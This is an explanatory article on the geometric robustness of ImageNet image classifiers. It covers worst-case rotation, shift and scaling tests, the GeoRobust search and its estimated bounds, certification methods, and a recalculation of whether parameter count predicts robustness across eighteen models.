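# Geometric robustness of ImageNet classifiers: do parameter count and depth predict resistance to rotation, shift and scaling?

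## The question, the models and the ways of scoring robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, often change their answer when someone turns the picture a few degrees, moves it sideways or resizes it. Geometric robustness is how well a classifier keeps its correct answer under those changes. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested eighteen ImageNet classifiers and reported that networks with more parameters are more robust, and that adding layers helps more than widening them. If that holds, someone choosing a classifier for a camera that tilts has a reason to pay for a larger and deeper network. If the pattern only reflects other things that large networks tend to share, such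 as more training data, the money may be better spent on those, and a tester cannot infer robustness from the parameter count.

### The photographs and the networks

Most work on the question uses data from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Since 2012 it has had 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers withheld the test labels, so researchers usually score their models on the validation set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered validation photographs that a model classifies correctly, typically from a crop of 224 by 224 pixels.

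A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which combines its inputs using learned weights. The parameter count is the total number of these weights. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of channels or units in each layer. A channel is one map of responses, for instance to edges at a certain angle.

Two families of network come up repeatedly. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across the picture. A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network in which each block adds its output to its input, so a block that isn't useful can pass its input along. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* because plain networks had become harder to train as they got deeper. Their ImageNet versions have 18, 34, 50, 101 or 152 layers and are named by depth, as in ResNet-50.

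*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. The model cuts an image into square patches and relates them by attention, an operation in which every patch draws information from every other patch. A 224 × 224-pixel image cut into 16 × 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. ViT-B/16 is the base-size model with 16 × 16-pixel patches.

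The table gives typical model sizes. The parameter counts come from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) for the convolutional networks and from Dosovitskiy and colleagues for the transformers.

| Network | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18 | standard | 11.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | standard | 21.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | standard | 25.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | standard | 60.2 |
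| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 50 | inner layers doubled | 68.9 |
| ResNet-18, widened | 18 | tripled | 101.8 |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 units | 86 |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 units | 307 |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 1,280 units | 632 |

Parameter count and depth do not always rise together in these models. The widened 18-layer ResNet has more parameters than the 152-layer one. Going from 34 to 50 layers adds only about 17% to the parameter count, because ResNet-50 uses a block that needs fewer parameters: it reduces the number of channels before its main filter and increases it again afterwards.

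A layer of 3 by 3 filters with *c* input channels and *c* output channels has 9*c*² weights, so doubling the number of such layers doubles the parameter count, while doubling their width roughly quadruples it. The transformers follow the same rule. ViT-Large has twice as many layers as ViT-Base and is 1.33 times as wide, so it should have 2 × 1.33², or about 3.6, times as many parameters, which matches the actual counts of 307 million and 86 million. Because both depth and width change between these two models, comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. A transformer's 12 layers are also not equivalent to 12 of a ResNet's 50, because each transformer layer contains an attention step and a small two-layer network, so depth is best compared within a family.

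### Rotating, scaling and shifting a picture

Software that transforms a picture usually works backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it calculates which point of the old picture should supply the colour. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, write this calculation as a matrix with two rows and three columns. For a rotation by an angle γ, a uniform scaling by λ and a shift by *t*ₓ and *t*ᵧ, the matrix is:

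$$
\begin{bmatrix} x_{\text{old}} \\ y_{\text{old}} \end{bmatrix} =
\begin{bmatrix} \lambda\cos\gamma & -\lambda\sin\gamma & t_x \\ \lambda\sin\gamma & \lambda\cos\gamma & t_y \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} x_{\text{new}} \\ y_{\text{new}} \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}
$$

The origin is the centre of the picture. The first two columns rotate and scale, and the third shifts. Because the calculation maps new coordinates to old ones, a λ of 0.5 magnifies the picture. The new picture covers only the middle half of the old one in each direction, so objects appear twice as large.

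(The matrix that Wang and colleagues print multiplies only the cosines by λ and leaves the sines alone. That still produces a rotation and a uniform scaling, but in slightly different amounts. Setting γ to 20° and λ to 0.9 gives a rotation of about 22° and a scaling of about 0.91.)

The point given by the matrix rarely falls exactly on a pixel. For example, under a 20° rotation with no scaling or shift, a new pixel 100 pixels to the side of the centre should take its colour from the point (93.97, 34.20), which lies between pixels in the old picture. Interpolation fills in the value from the neighbouring pixels. The crudest method copies the nearest pixel, (94, 34). Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels and gives more weight to the closer ones. In this case, (94, 34) gets 77% of the weight, (94, 35) gets 20% and the other two get 3% combined.

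Averaging blurs fine detail a little. Shrinking can also cause aliasing, the distortion that arises when a signal is sampled too coarsely for the detail it contains. If the new picture is a quarter of the old one's width and height, averaging four neighbours for each new pixel leaves most of the old pixels unused, and a fine pattern such as a mesh can turn into a coarse pattern that was not in the original. Jaderberg and colleagues warn of aliasing with bilinear interpolation.

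Rotating or shifting a picture inside a fixed frame leaves part of the frame empty, so a test must specify how to fill it. Rotating a square picture by 20° leaves about 12% of the frame empty, and shifting it by a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height leaves 19% empty. In both cases an equal area of the original leaves the frame, possibly with part of the object in it. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, fill the gap with black pixels in their main tests. They also try mirroring the picture at its border, and a "black canvas" version that surrounds the picture with black before moving it, so that nothing gets cut off.

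*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) avoids filling when it tests shifts on ImageNet by cutting the 224-pixel crop from a larger photograph, at a slightly different place each time. This creates no artificial border, but real content enters on one side and leaves on the other, so the two crops are not exactly the same picture moved. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) notes that even a network designed to ignore shifts may therefore give different answers on such crops.

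A network may therefore misclassify a rotated picture because of the new orientation, or because of the blur, the black corners or the lost content. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes a useful control, which is to rotate the picture and then rotate it back by the known angle before classifying it. The object is then upright again, so any remaining loss of accuracy comes from rotating and cropping. A network may also detect traces of the rotation software that people cannot see. To test for that, *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* (2023) uses photographs of printed pictures that the experimenters turned by hand in steps of 30 degrees.

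### From answers to a score

Average-case accuracy is accuracy under fixed or randomly drawn transformations, with no search for the most damaging one. For example, *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) rotates every picture by fixed angles of 15, 30 and 45 degrees in each direction and rescales it by fixed factors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Instead of shifting the picture, it takes ten crops of 224 by 224 pixels from a version whose shorter side is 336 pixels.

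Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the most damaging transformation found within a stated range. If a classifier gets every image right at nine out of ten angles and wrong at the tenth, with the bad angle differing from image to image, its average-case accuracy over those ten angles is 90% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. A search that misses the bad angle counts the image as correct, so a measured worst-case accuracy can be too high but not too low.

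Verified accuracy is meant to be a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. An image's margin is the network's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other category, and the network's answer is right when the margin is above zero. A verification method calculates a lower bound on the margin across the whole range of transformations, including untested ones. Verified accuracy is the share of images for which that bound is above zero. If the bound is proven, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the verified accuracy and the accuracy found by the search. Wang and colleagues estimate their bound from the transformations they sample, so their verified accuracy is not a strict guarantee.

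Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer before and after a transformation, whether or not the answer is right. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) measure it in *Alias-Free ViT* by counting the predictions that stay the same after a random shift, while Zhang compares two randomly shifted copies of each picture. Consistency means little without an accuracy figure, because a program that answers "goldfish" to everything scores 100% on consistency and 0.1% on accuracy.

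Consistency concerns only the final prediction, while the related terms invariance and equivariance describe what the network computes before reaching it. An output is invariant if it stays the same when the input is transformed, and equivariant if it transforms in step with the input. For example, when the picture shifts, an equivariant map of detected edges shifts by the same amount. A classifier's last layer should ideally be invariant, since shifting a picture of a cat doesn't change the correct label, but its early layers should be equivariant so that later layers can use the position of the ears relative to the whiskers.

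The last choice is whether to report a model's accuracy on altered images or its drop from the accuracy on unaltered ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of more general changes to images, lists both. A hypothetical example shows why both may be useful. Model A falls from 80% on unaltered images to 60% on rotated ones, while model B falls from 70% to 56%. A is four percentage points more accurate on rotated images. But B loses fewer points, 14 against A's 20, and keeps a larger share of its original accuracy, 80% against 75%.

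Which model is more robust depends on the purpose. For someone who has to pick one of the two and expects rotated pictures, A is the sensible choice because it makes fewer mistakes, even though B has the better ratio. For someone asking what makes a network insensitive to rotation, the share of accuracy retained is more relevant, because A's lead may only be the lead it already had on upright pictures. But a model that falls from 10% to 9% accuracy retains 90%, so a high ratio doesn't mean a model is accurate. In average-case tests, the ratio is also not exactly the share of initially correct answers that survive, since a rotation occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

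### Telling size apart from accuracy

The A and B example shows the main statistical difficulty. Suppose someone lists the size, clean accuracy and accuracy on transformed pictures of a few dozen classifiers, and uses the last of these as the measure of robustness.

Correlation measures how closely two of these columns move together. It ranges from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. A rank correlation uses the order of the models instead of the raw numbers. This helps with parameter counts, where one very large network could otherwise dominate the result.

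A positive correlation between size and robustness does not yet show that size is doing the work. Larger networks are often more accurate on ordinary pictures, and a network that is more accurate on ordinary pictures has more correct answers to keep on rotated ones. Partial correlation asks what remains of the link once clean accuracy is taken out. In effect, it predicts each model's robustness from its clean accuracy, predicts its size from its clean accuracy as well, and then checks whether models that are larger than predicted are also more robust than predicted. With *S* for size, *A* for clean accuracy and *R* for robustness, the formula is:

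$$
r_{SR\cdot A} = \frac{r_{SR} - r_{SA}\,r_{RA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{RA}^2)}}
$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the correlation is 0.5 between size and robustness, 0.6 between size and clean accuracy, and 0.8 between robustness and clean accuracy. The partial correlation between size and robustness, controlling for clean accuracy, is then (0.5 − 0.48) / 0.48, or about 0.04, down from 0.5.

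The partial correlation tests whether size brings robustness beyond what clean accuracy alone would predict. If larger networks are more accurate because they are larger, and more robust because they are more accurate, then size does contribute to robustness through accuracy. The partial correlation removes that contribution, so a value near zero would not show that size has no effect on robustness.

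Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both of the things being compared and so creates or hides a link between them. Training data is an obvious candidate. He and colleagues trained their ImageNet ResNets on the 1.28 million challenge photographs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained vision transformers on a 14-million-image version of ImageNet and on JFT, a Google collection of 303 million images, before adapting them to the challenge categories. Those large transformers therefore differ from the ResNets in size, architecture and training data all at once. Adjusting for clean accuracy may not fix this, because two models with the same clean accuracy can have been trained on very different numbers of tilted, off-centre or distant objects.

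## Searches for the worst rotation, shift and scaling

In 2017, two groups ran worst-case tests on ImageNet classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues fixed a range of rotations and shifts and counted the pictures that a network classified correctly throughout that range. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, instead looked for the smallest change to each picture that altered the network's classification. Wang and colleagues (2023) also fixed the range, and added scaling, a more efficient search and many more networks.

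### A grid search on ResNet-50

Engstrom and colleagues (2019) rotated each picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted it by up to 24 pixels, roughly a tenth of the picture, along each axis. They tried every combination of 31 angles and five positions per axis, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each picture. They counted a picture as a failure if the network misclassified any version.

The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50. With standard training, it correctly classified 76.0% of unaltered pictures and 63.4% after a single random rotation and shift. It classified only 31.4% correctly at every combination of rotation and shift in the grid. Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. Accuracy fell to 45.0% with a grid of rotations alone and to 60.4% with a grid of shifts alone.

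They also tried two searches that needed less computation. Taking the worst of ten random transformations gave an accuracy of 47.8%, so ten tries were enough to reveal much of the weakness. The second method, gradient search, is the usual way to attack a classifier through small changes to an image's pixels. It calculates which small change would raise the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fastest, makes that change and repeats. Using it to adjust the angle and shift for 200 steps only lowered accuracy to 63.1%, about the same as one random transformation.

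When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual pictures, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, so it can miss a much higher one a few degrees away. The misclassified angles for a single picture also come in separate patches, so a network may be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 12 and right again at 15. A grid search doesn't follow the slope, so it doesn't get stuck on low peaks, and the computation is still manageable because only the angle and the two shifts vary.

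Worst-case accuracy therefore depends partly on how thorough the search is. For the same ResNet-50 and the same range, it falls from 63% to 48% to 31% as the search becomes more thorough.

Engstrom and colleagues then changed the training and left the architecture alone:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Unaltered pictures | One random transformation | Worst of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
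| Standard, without random crops | 70.8% | 59.1% | 16.5% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| On the worst of ten transformations | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures, a form of data augmentation, raised worst-case accuracy on the grid by only 1.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten. Widening the training range to 40 degrees and 32 pixels brought worst-case accuracy to only 33.9%.

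Drawing ten random transformations of each training picture and training on the one with the highest loss did help. This took about six times as long as standard training but did not reduce accuracy on upright pictures. When the network also classified several randomly transformed copies of each test picture and took a majority vote, accuracy on the grid rose to 56%.

All the networks in the table have the same depth and number of parameters, yet their worst-case accuracy ranges from 16.5% to 52.8%. Even leaving out random crops, a routine part of ImageNet training, roughly halves worst-case accuracy. Comparisons of large and small networks therefore need to use the same training recipe for both. Otherwise, an effect of training about this large may be mistaken for an effect of size.

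Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether the network failed only because parts of the object left the frame. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures padded to keep the whole picture in view, the "black canvas" version. It scored 73.6% on unaltered pictures and 15.4% on the grid, so lost content can't be the main explanation.

### The shortest path to a different answer

Kanbak and colleagues express robustness as a distance. A picture with *n* pixels is a point in a space with *n* dimensions, and gradually rotating the picture moves that point along a curve. The rotated, shifted and resized versions of one picture form a curved surface, or manifold. Their algorithm, ManiFool, searches for a short path along this surface from the original picture to a version that the network labels differently.

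Each step starts with the gap between the network's score for its current answer and its score for a rival category. The gradient of this gap, ∇*f*, shows which changes to the pixels would shrink it fastest, but most such changes don't correspond to any rotation, shift or scaling. ManiFool therefore finds the closest match among the changes that small transformations can produce:

$$
u = -(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}\,\nabla f
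$$

Each column of the matrix *J* shows how much every pixel changes when one kind of transformation turns, moves or resizes the picture very slightly. The ordinary least-squares formula, which is also used to fit a line to data, gives *u*, the amount of each transformation to apply. The algorithm applies the transformation, adds a fraction of the previous step to help it avoid getting stuck, and repeats until the label changes. It does this for several of the likeliest rival categories and keeps the smallest transformation it finds.

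Kanbak and colleagues measure the path by dividing it into small steps, adding up the pixel distances between successive pictures, and dividing the total by the overall magnitude of the original picture's pixel values. The network's invariance score is the average over many pictures, and a higher score means that pictures have to change more before the network changes its label. The score puts degrees, pixels and scale factors on a single scale. It counts any change of label, even if the first label was wrong, so it is closer to a worst-case form of consistency than to worst-case accuracy.

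They applied this to 5,000 validation photographs and pretrained versions of AlexNet (an early convolutional network), several ResNets and several VGGs. The VGGs are plain convolutional networks without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, and the number in their names again gives the depth. Within both the VGG and ResNet families, invariance rose with depth for every set of transformations tested.

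The pattern did not hold between the families. ResNet-18 was less invariant than VGG-16 despite being slightly deeper, and VGG-16 was less invariant than ResNet-50 despite having more parameters. Kanbak and colleagues concluded that neither depth nor parameter count was the only decisive factor. Their effects can't be separated using the trend within the ResNets, because the deeper ResNets also have more parameters and are more accurate on ordinary photographs.

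Engstrom and colleagues also questioned how close ManiFool's paths come to the shortest ones, because it follows gradients and gradient-based search did badly in their own tests. If deeper networks have bumpier loss surfaces, ManiFool might take longer detours on them and overstate their robustness.

Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with Manitest, a slower algorithm that works through a grid, on a small network for handwritten digits. ManiFool's average path was about 9% longer for shifts (1.68 against 1.54) and 1% longer for rotation, shift and scaling together (1.26 against 1.25). These small differences are reassuring, but the network had only two convolutional layers, which makes it an easy case.

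A second measurement, which uses no gradients, gives better evidence. Ten random transformations of a given path length were applied to each of 5,000 photographs to find the length at which half the answers changed. This length also increased with depth within families, so the trend is probably not just a product of the search. The ranking of the networks changed somewhat, with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 doing better relative to the VGGs under random transformations.

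Training also affected this score. Kanbak and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 one more pass through the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When ManiFool had transformed the pictures, the network's invariance score rose from 1.13 to 1.78. With random transformations of similar length it rose to 1.55, and with the ordinary pictures the score was 1.10.

### How GeoRobust searches

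Adding scaling to a grid over rotation and the two shifts greatly increases the number of queries, where a query is one run of the network on one transformed picture. With 31 values for each of the four numbers, every picture would need 923,521 queries. GeoRobust, a program by Wang and colleagues, uses far fewer by concentrating on the parts of the range where a failure looks most likely. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any architecture. Its basic procedure comes from DIRECT, a general optimisation algorithm from 1993.

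The quantity to minimise is the margin between the correct category and its closest rival:

$$
\ell(\theta) = F_y(T_\theta(x)) - \max_{k \neq y} F_k(T_\theta(x))
$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is its correct category, *F* gives the network's scores, and *T* is the transformation, whose settings θ are an angle, a scale factor and two shifts. The network fails on a picture if the margin falls below zero anywhere in the range of θ.

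The four ranges form a four-dimensional box. GeoRobust rescales it so that every side has length 1 and the unaltered picture sits at the centre. It then tests the two points a third of a side from the centre along each dimension. With the ranges of the ImageNet benchmark (±20 degrees, ±10% scaling and ±22.4 pixels), the first queries are rotations of 13.3 degrees either way, scale factors of 0.933 and 1.067, and shifts of 14.9 pixels left, right, up and down.

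The program then cuts the sides of the box into thirds, making nine smaller boxes centred on those eight points and the original centre. It cuts first along the dimension where it found the lowest margin, so the most damaging transformation so far lies in one of the largest new boxes, with more room to explore around it.

The program next chooses which boxes to divide further. Suppose the margin changes by at most *K* per unit of distance, where *K* is called a Lipschitz constant. In a box whose centre *c* has margin ℓ(*c*) and whose longest side is 2σ, the margin then can't fall below about ℓ(*c*) − *K*σ. A box is worth dividing either because the margin at its centre is already low or because the box is large and mostly unexplored.

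Nobody knows *K* for a large network. DIRECT gets around this by choosing every box that would have the lowest possible margin for *some* value of *K*. Consider three boxes with invented numbers:

| Box | Margin at centre | σ | Lowest possible margin if *K* = 1 | Lowest possible margin if *K* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1/6 | 0.83 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1/6 | 2.83 | 2 |

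Box B is the best choice if the slope is gentle and box A if it is steep, so the algorithm divides both. Box C is the same size as B but has a higher margin, so it is not the best choice for any value of *K*. The algorithm also skips boxes that could improve only negligibly on the lowest margin found so far.

In each round, DIRECT normally selects only the best box of each size. A graphics processor can run a network on a batch of pictures in little more time than on one, so GeoRobust also selects some runners-up that DIRECT would probably have selected within a few rounds. The benchmark allowed two boxes of each size per round. It also limited the search to six cuts along each dimension, so the smallest boxes spanned 1/729 of the range, or about 0.05 degrees of rotation. The search ran for at most 150 rounds and 3,000 queries per picture.

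### What the lower bound guarantees

When the search stops, GeoRobust reports the lowest margin it found and an estimate of how much lower the true minimum could be. The estimate is

$$
\ell^{*} = \ell(c_o) - \hat{K}\,\bar{\sigma}_o
$$

where *c*ₒ is the most damaging transformation found, σ̄ₒ is half the sum of the sides of the box around it, and *K̂* is the steepest slope between any two neighbouring points that the program queried. Wang and colleagues call a picture verified if ℓ* is above zero.

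The bound can be wrong because *K̂* is only the largest slope observed so far, and the true slope between two queried points may be steeper. Suppose that only rotation matters, the lowest margin found is 0.8, and the box around it extends half a degree either way. If the steepest slope observed is 1 per degree, the bound is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the picture counts as verified. But if the margin actually falls by 2 per degree on one side, it reaches −0.2 at the edge of the box, where the network misclassifies the picture.

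The formula also covers only the box around the best point. If the true minimum lies in another part of the range, which the search covered only coarsely, the bound may miss it. Wang and colleagues state that the estimate holds if the program has located a box that contains the minimum.

Verified accuracy may also be too low. One steep slope anywhere in the range raises *K̂* everywhere, which can push ℓ* below zero for a picture that the network classifies correctly under every transformation. Two networks with equal worst-case accuracy can therefore differ in verified accuracy if one has a more jagged margin.

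The paper proves that the search converges. If the network's slope never exceeds *K*, then after *T* rounds in *n* dimensions, the lowest margin found lies within *K* × (*T* + 1)^(−1/*n*) of the true minimum. For four dimensions and 150 rounds, the factor multiplying *K* is about 0.29. If *K* were 10 units of margin per full width of the range, the theorem would guarantee a result only within 2.9 units of the minimum, and halving that distance would take about sixteen times as many rounds. Real searches probably do better, since the proof assumes that the program divides only one box per round. Still, the theorem doesn't prove that a picture counted as verified in the benchmark is robust.

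The estimate seems to work well when only one number varies. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, GeoRobust's verified accuracy equalled the accuracy under a 2,000-query grid in all five tests of rotation or scaling. The ImageNet benchmark varies four numbers at once, which is harder to check.

### Comparison with grid and random search

Wang and colleagues tested the program against simpler searches on a ResNet-50 that classified 74% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. They used the benchmark's ranges. The table gives the resulting accuracy for several combinations, with the average number of queries per picture in brackets.

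| Allowed changes | GeoRobust | Random search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% (667) | 58% (2,000) | 58% (2,000) |
| Rotation and shift | 46% (1,187) | 51% (6,000) | 49% (10,000) |
| Scaling and shift | 57% (1,170) | 60% (6,000) | 57% (10,000) |
| All three | 46% (1,295) | 49% (8,000) | 46% (100,000) |

For rotation alone, the search method makes no difference. For rotation, shift and scaling combined, GeoRobust matched the grid's accuracy with about 1/77 of the queries, taking 4.5 seconds per picture compared with the grid's 251. Random search did worse as the number of dimensions grew. It gave 59% for scaling alone and 60% for scaling with shifts, which can't both be true worst-case figures, because allowing more transformations cannot raise worst-case accuracy.

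The columns, however, measure slightly different things. The grid and random figures count pictures for which the search found no failure, while GeoRobust's count pictures whose estimated bound is above zero. GeoRobust's 46% may be lower than the grid's 49% because it found failures that the grid missed, or because it couldn't verify some pictures that have none. Wang and colleagues also compared the lowest margins directly and judged GeoRobust's precision good with few queries. They judged it slightly worse for shifts alone, which they suggest may be due to distortion from bilinear interpolation.

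The speed made it practical to survey many networks. A grid search of 18 networks on 500 pictures each would take about 26 days on one graphics card at 251 seconds per picture, compared with about half a day at 4.5 seconds.

### The benchmark and its four conclusions

Wang and colleagues benchmarked eighteen pretrained ImageNet classifiers from a public library. They allowed any combination of rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 22.4 pixels (a tenth of a 224-pixel picture) and scale factors from 0.9 to 1.1. Engstrom and colleagues allowed larger rotations and no scaling, so accuracies from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

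If the program uses the matrix as printed, with the sine terms unscaled, the actual limits differ slightly from the nominal ones. A nominal rotation of 20 degrees and scaling of 1.1 then become about 18.3 degrees and 1.09. The same altered limits applied to every network, so this shouldn't favour any of them by much.

The paper draws four conclusions from the results:

1. Models with more parameters "appear to have better geometric robustness" than models with fewer.
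2. Widening a network seems to improve geometric robustness less than deepening it.
3. The large version of BEiT was the most robust model and the base version the second most robust. BEiT is a vision transformer whose developers first trained it to fill in hidden patches of pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that this "bidirectional modelling" could help a network learn geometric information.
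4. Adversarial training, which uses pictures with small, deliberately misleading changes to their pixels, does not significantly improve geometric robustness. This rests on two versions of Inception v3, a convolutional network, one of them adversarially trained.

The paper words the first two findings cautiously alongside the results, but in its closing section it states without qualification that larger networks are more robust and that depth helps more than width. The fourth finding is consistent with that of Engstrom and colleagues, who found that training against pixel changes gave no general protection from rotations and shifts on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

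The third conclusion complicates the first. If BEiT's training method accounts for its lead, then training differs between these models in ways that affect robustness, and some of the apparent benefit of size may come from those differences. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the networks under a common recipe, as a test of size alone would require. Kanbak and colleagues' comparison of VGGs and ResNets is another reason for caution, because parameter count did not predict the order of robustness across those families.

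### Later certificates and worst-case tests

Other work aims for proven bounds. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DeepG system, on which several later methods build. For each pixel, DeepG samples the brightness at various angles within a small interval, fits one straight line below the samples and another above them, and moves the lines far enough apart to cover the angles in between. A second program works out every score the network could give to any picture between the lines.

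DeepG also relies on an upper limit on the slope, but here it is the slope of a single pixel's brightness. DeepG can derive this limit from the formulas for rotation and interpolation instead of estimating it from observed slopes. However, the second program must trace the bounds through every layer, which becomes slow or imprecise in large networks.

In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced each straight line with two joined segments, which fit the true curve more closely. For a small convolutional network tested on 50 handwritten digits with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the share certified rose from 20% to 48%. The method found neither a proof nor a failing rotation for the other 52% within its limit of 30 minutes per case.

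In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reformulated DeepG's calculations for graphics processors. They report that their method scales to TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories, while DeepG and Batten and colleagues' method do not. They tested a pretrained network from a 2024 competition for verification tools, and the network had no special training for geometric robustness. It classified 59 of the first 100 test pictures correctly, and they certified 18 of these for rotations of up to 5 degrees. The network's true worst-case accuracy on the 100 pictures under these rotations could therefore be anywhere between 18% and 59%.

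They exclude randomised smoothing, whose certificates hold only with high probability, and a 2025 optimisation method that they class as unsound, because neither offers a deterministic guarantee. GeoRobust's estimated bound would not meet that standard either. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the line-fitting approach to the change of perspective when a camera moves relative to a flat object such as a road sign. Its case study is a classifier for airport runways.

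An exhaustive search is still practical on large networks if it covers only shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) follows the standard ImageNet procedure and scores a model by whether any shift from an allowed set of small shifts changes its answer. These shifts imitate a slight turn of the camera, whereas many earlier papers used cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the frame re-enter on the other. The paper concludes that modern networks still handle these camera-like shifts poorly.

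Michaeli and Soudry did use cyclic shifts, trying all 169 combinations of shifts of up to six whole pixels along each axis, and a second grid in half-pixel steps. Their standard vision transformer lost 25% of its accuracy in the "nano" size and 14% in the larger "small" size, so the bigger model was more robust, as Wang and colleagues would predict. Redesigning the layers to prevent aliasing reduced the accuracy loss to 2% in the nano model and less than 1% in the small one, so the redesigned nano model was far more robust than the larger standard one.

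## What the eighteen-model table shows when recalculated

Wang and colleagues report a positive correlation between parameter count and geometric robustness but give no coefficient. The correlations, pair counts and margins of error below are new calculations from the figures in their published table.

The table lists the models from smallest to largest. Attack accuracy is worst-case accuracy as GeoRobust's search measured it.

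| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gMLP | 19 | 77.96% | 40.8% | 36.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Inception v3 | 24 | 73.6% | 28.2% | 24.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 24 | 75.0% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.12% |
| Inception v4 | 43 | 78.4% | 40.2% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
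| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Mixer | 60 | 72.2% | 27.2% | 23.4% |
| BEiT, base | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| PiT | 74 | 79.4% | 36.6% | 20.0% |
| XCiT | 84 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 20.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT, large | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
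| ViT-L/16 | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |

PiT, XCiT and Swin are variants of the vision transformer, while gMLP and Mixer cut the picture into patches but relate them without attention.

### Parameter count and clean accuracy as predictors

Attack accuracy has a correlation of 0.40 with parameter count and 0.42 with its logarithm, which treats every doubling as an equal step. If size and robustness were unrelated, eighteen independent models would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.42, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval around 0.42 runs from −0.05 to 0.74, so the table is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one. This interval is probably too narrow, because several of the models are closely related and provide less evidence than eighteen independent models would.

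The rank correlation is weaker, at 0.23. In the table's 150 pairs of models with different parameter counts, the larger model has the higher attack accuracy in 86, or 57%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The correlation depends heavily on three models. Without the two largest, ViT-L/16 and the large BEiT, it falls from 0.42 to 0.20. Leaving out only ResNet-34, a small network with by far the lowest attack accuracy, gives 0.32, and leaving out all three gives −0.02. Removing all three is a harsh test, since they contribute most to the correlation, and there's no good reason to discard the two large transformers, which are the table's only evidence about networks above 100 million parameters. There is a better case for leaving out ResNet-34, because its figures look doubtful for other reasons.

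Clean accuracy predicts attack accuracy far better, with a correlation of 0.87. The model with the higher clean accuracy also has the higher attack accuracy in 124 of 151 pairs, or 82%. With clean accuracy held fixed, the partial correlation between attack accuracy and the logarithm of the parameter count is −0.33. This is not statistically significant (*p* is about 0.19), but the correlation would be expected to be positive if larger models were more robust.

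The negative partial correlation comes mostly from differences between architectures, so it isn't evidence that extra parameters do harm. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are fairly small, and their attack accuracies are 9 to 13 percentage points above what their clean accuracies predict. Swin, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and PiT are larger, and their attack accuracies are 7 to 11 points below. The partial correlation doesn't show whether this contrast is due to size, architecture or training.

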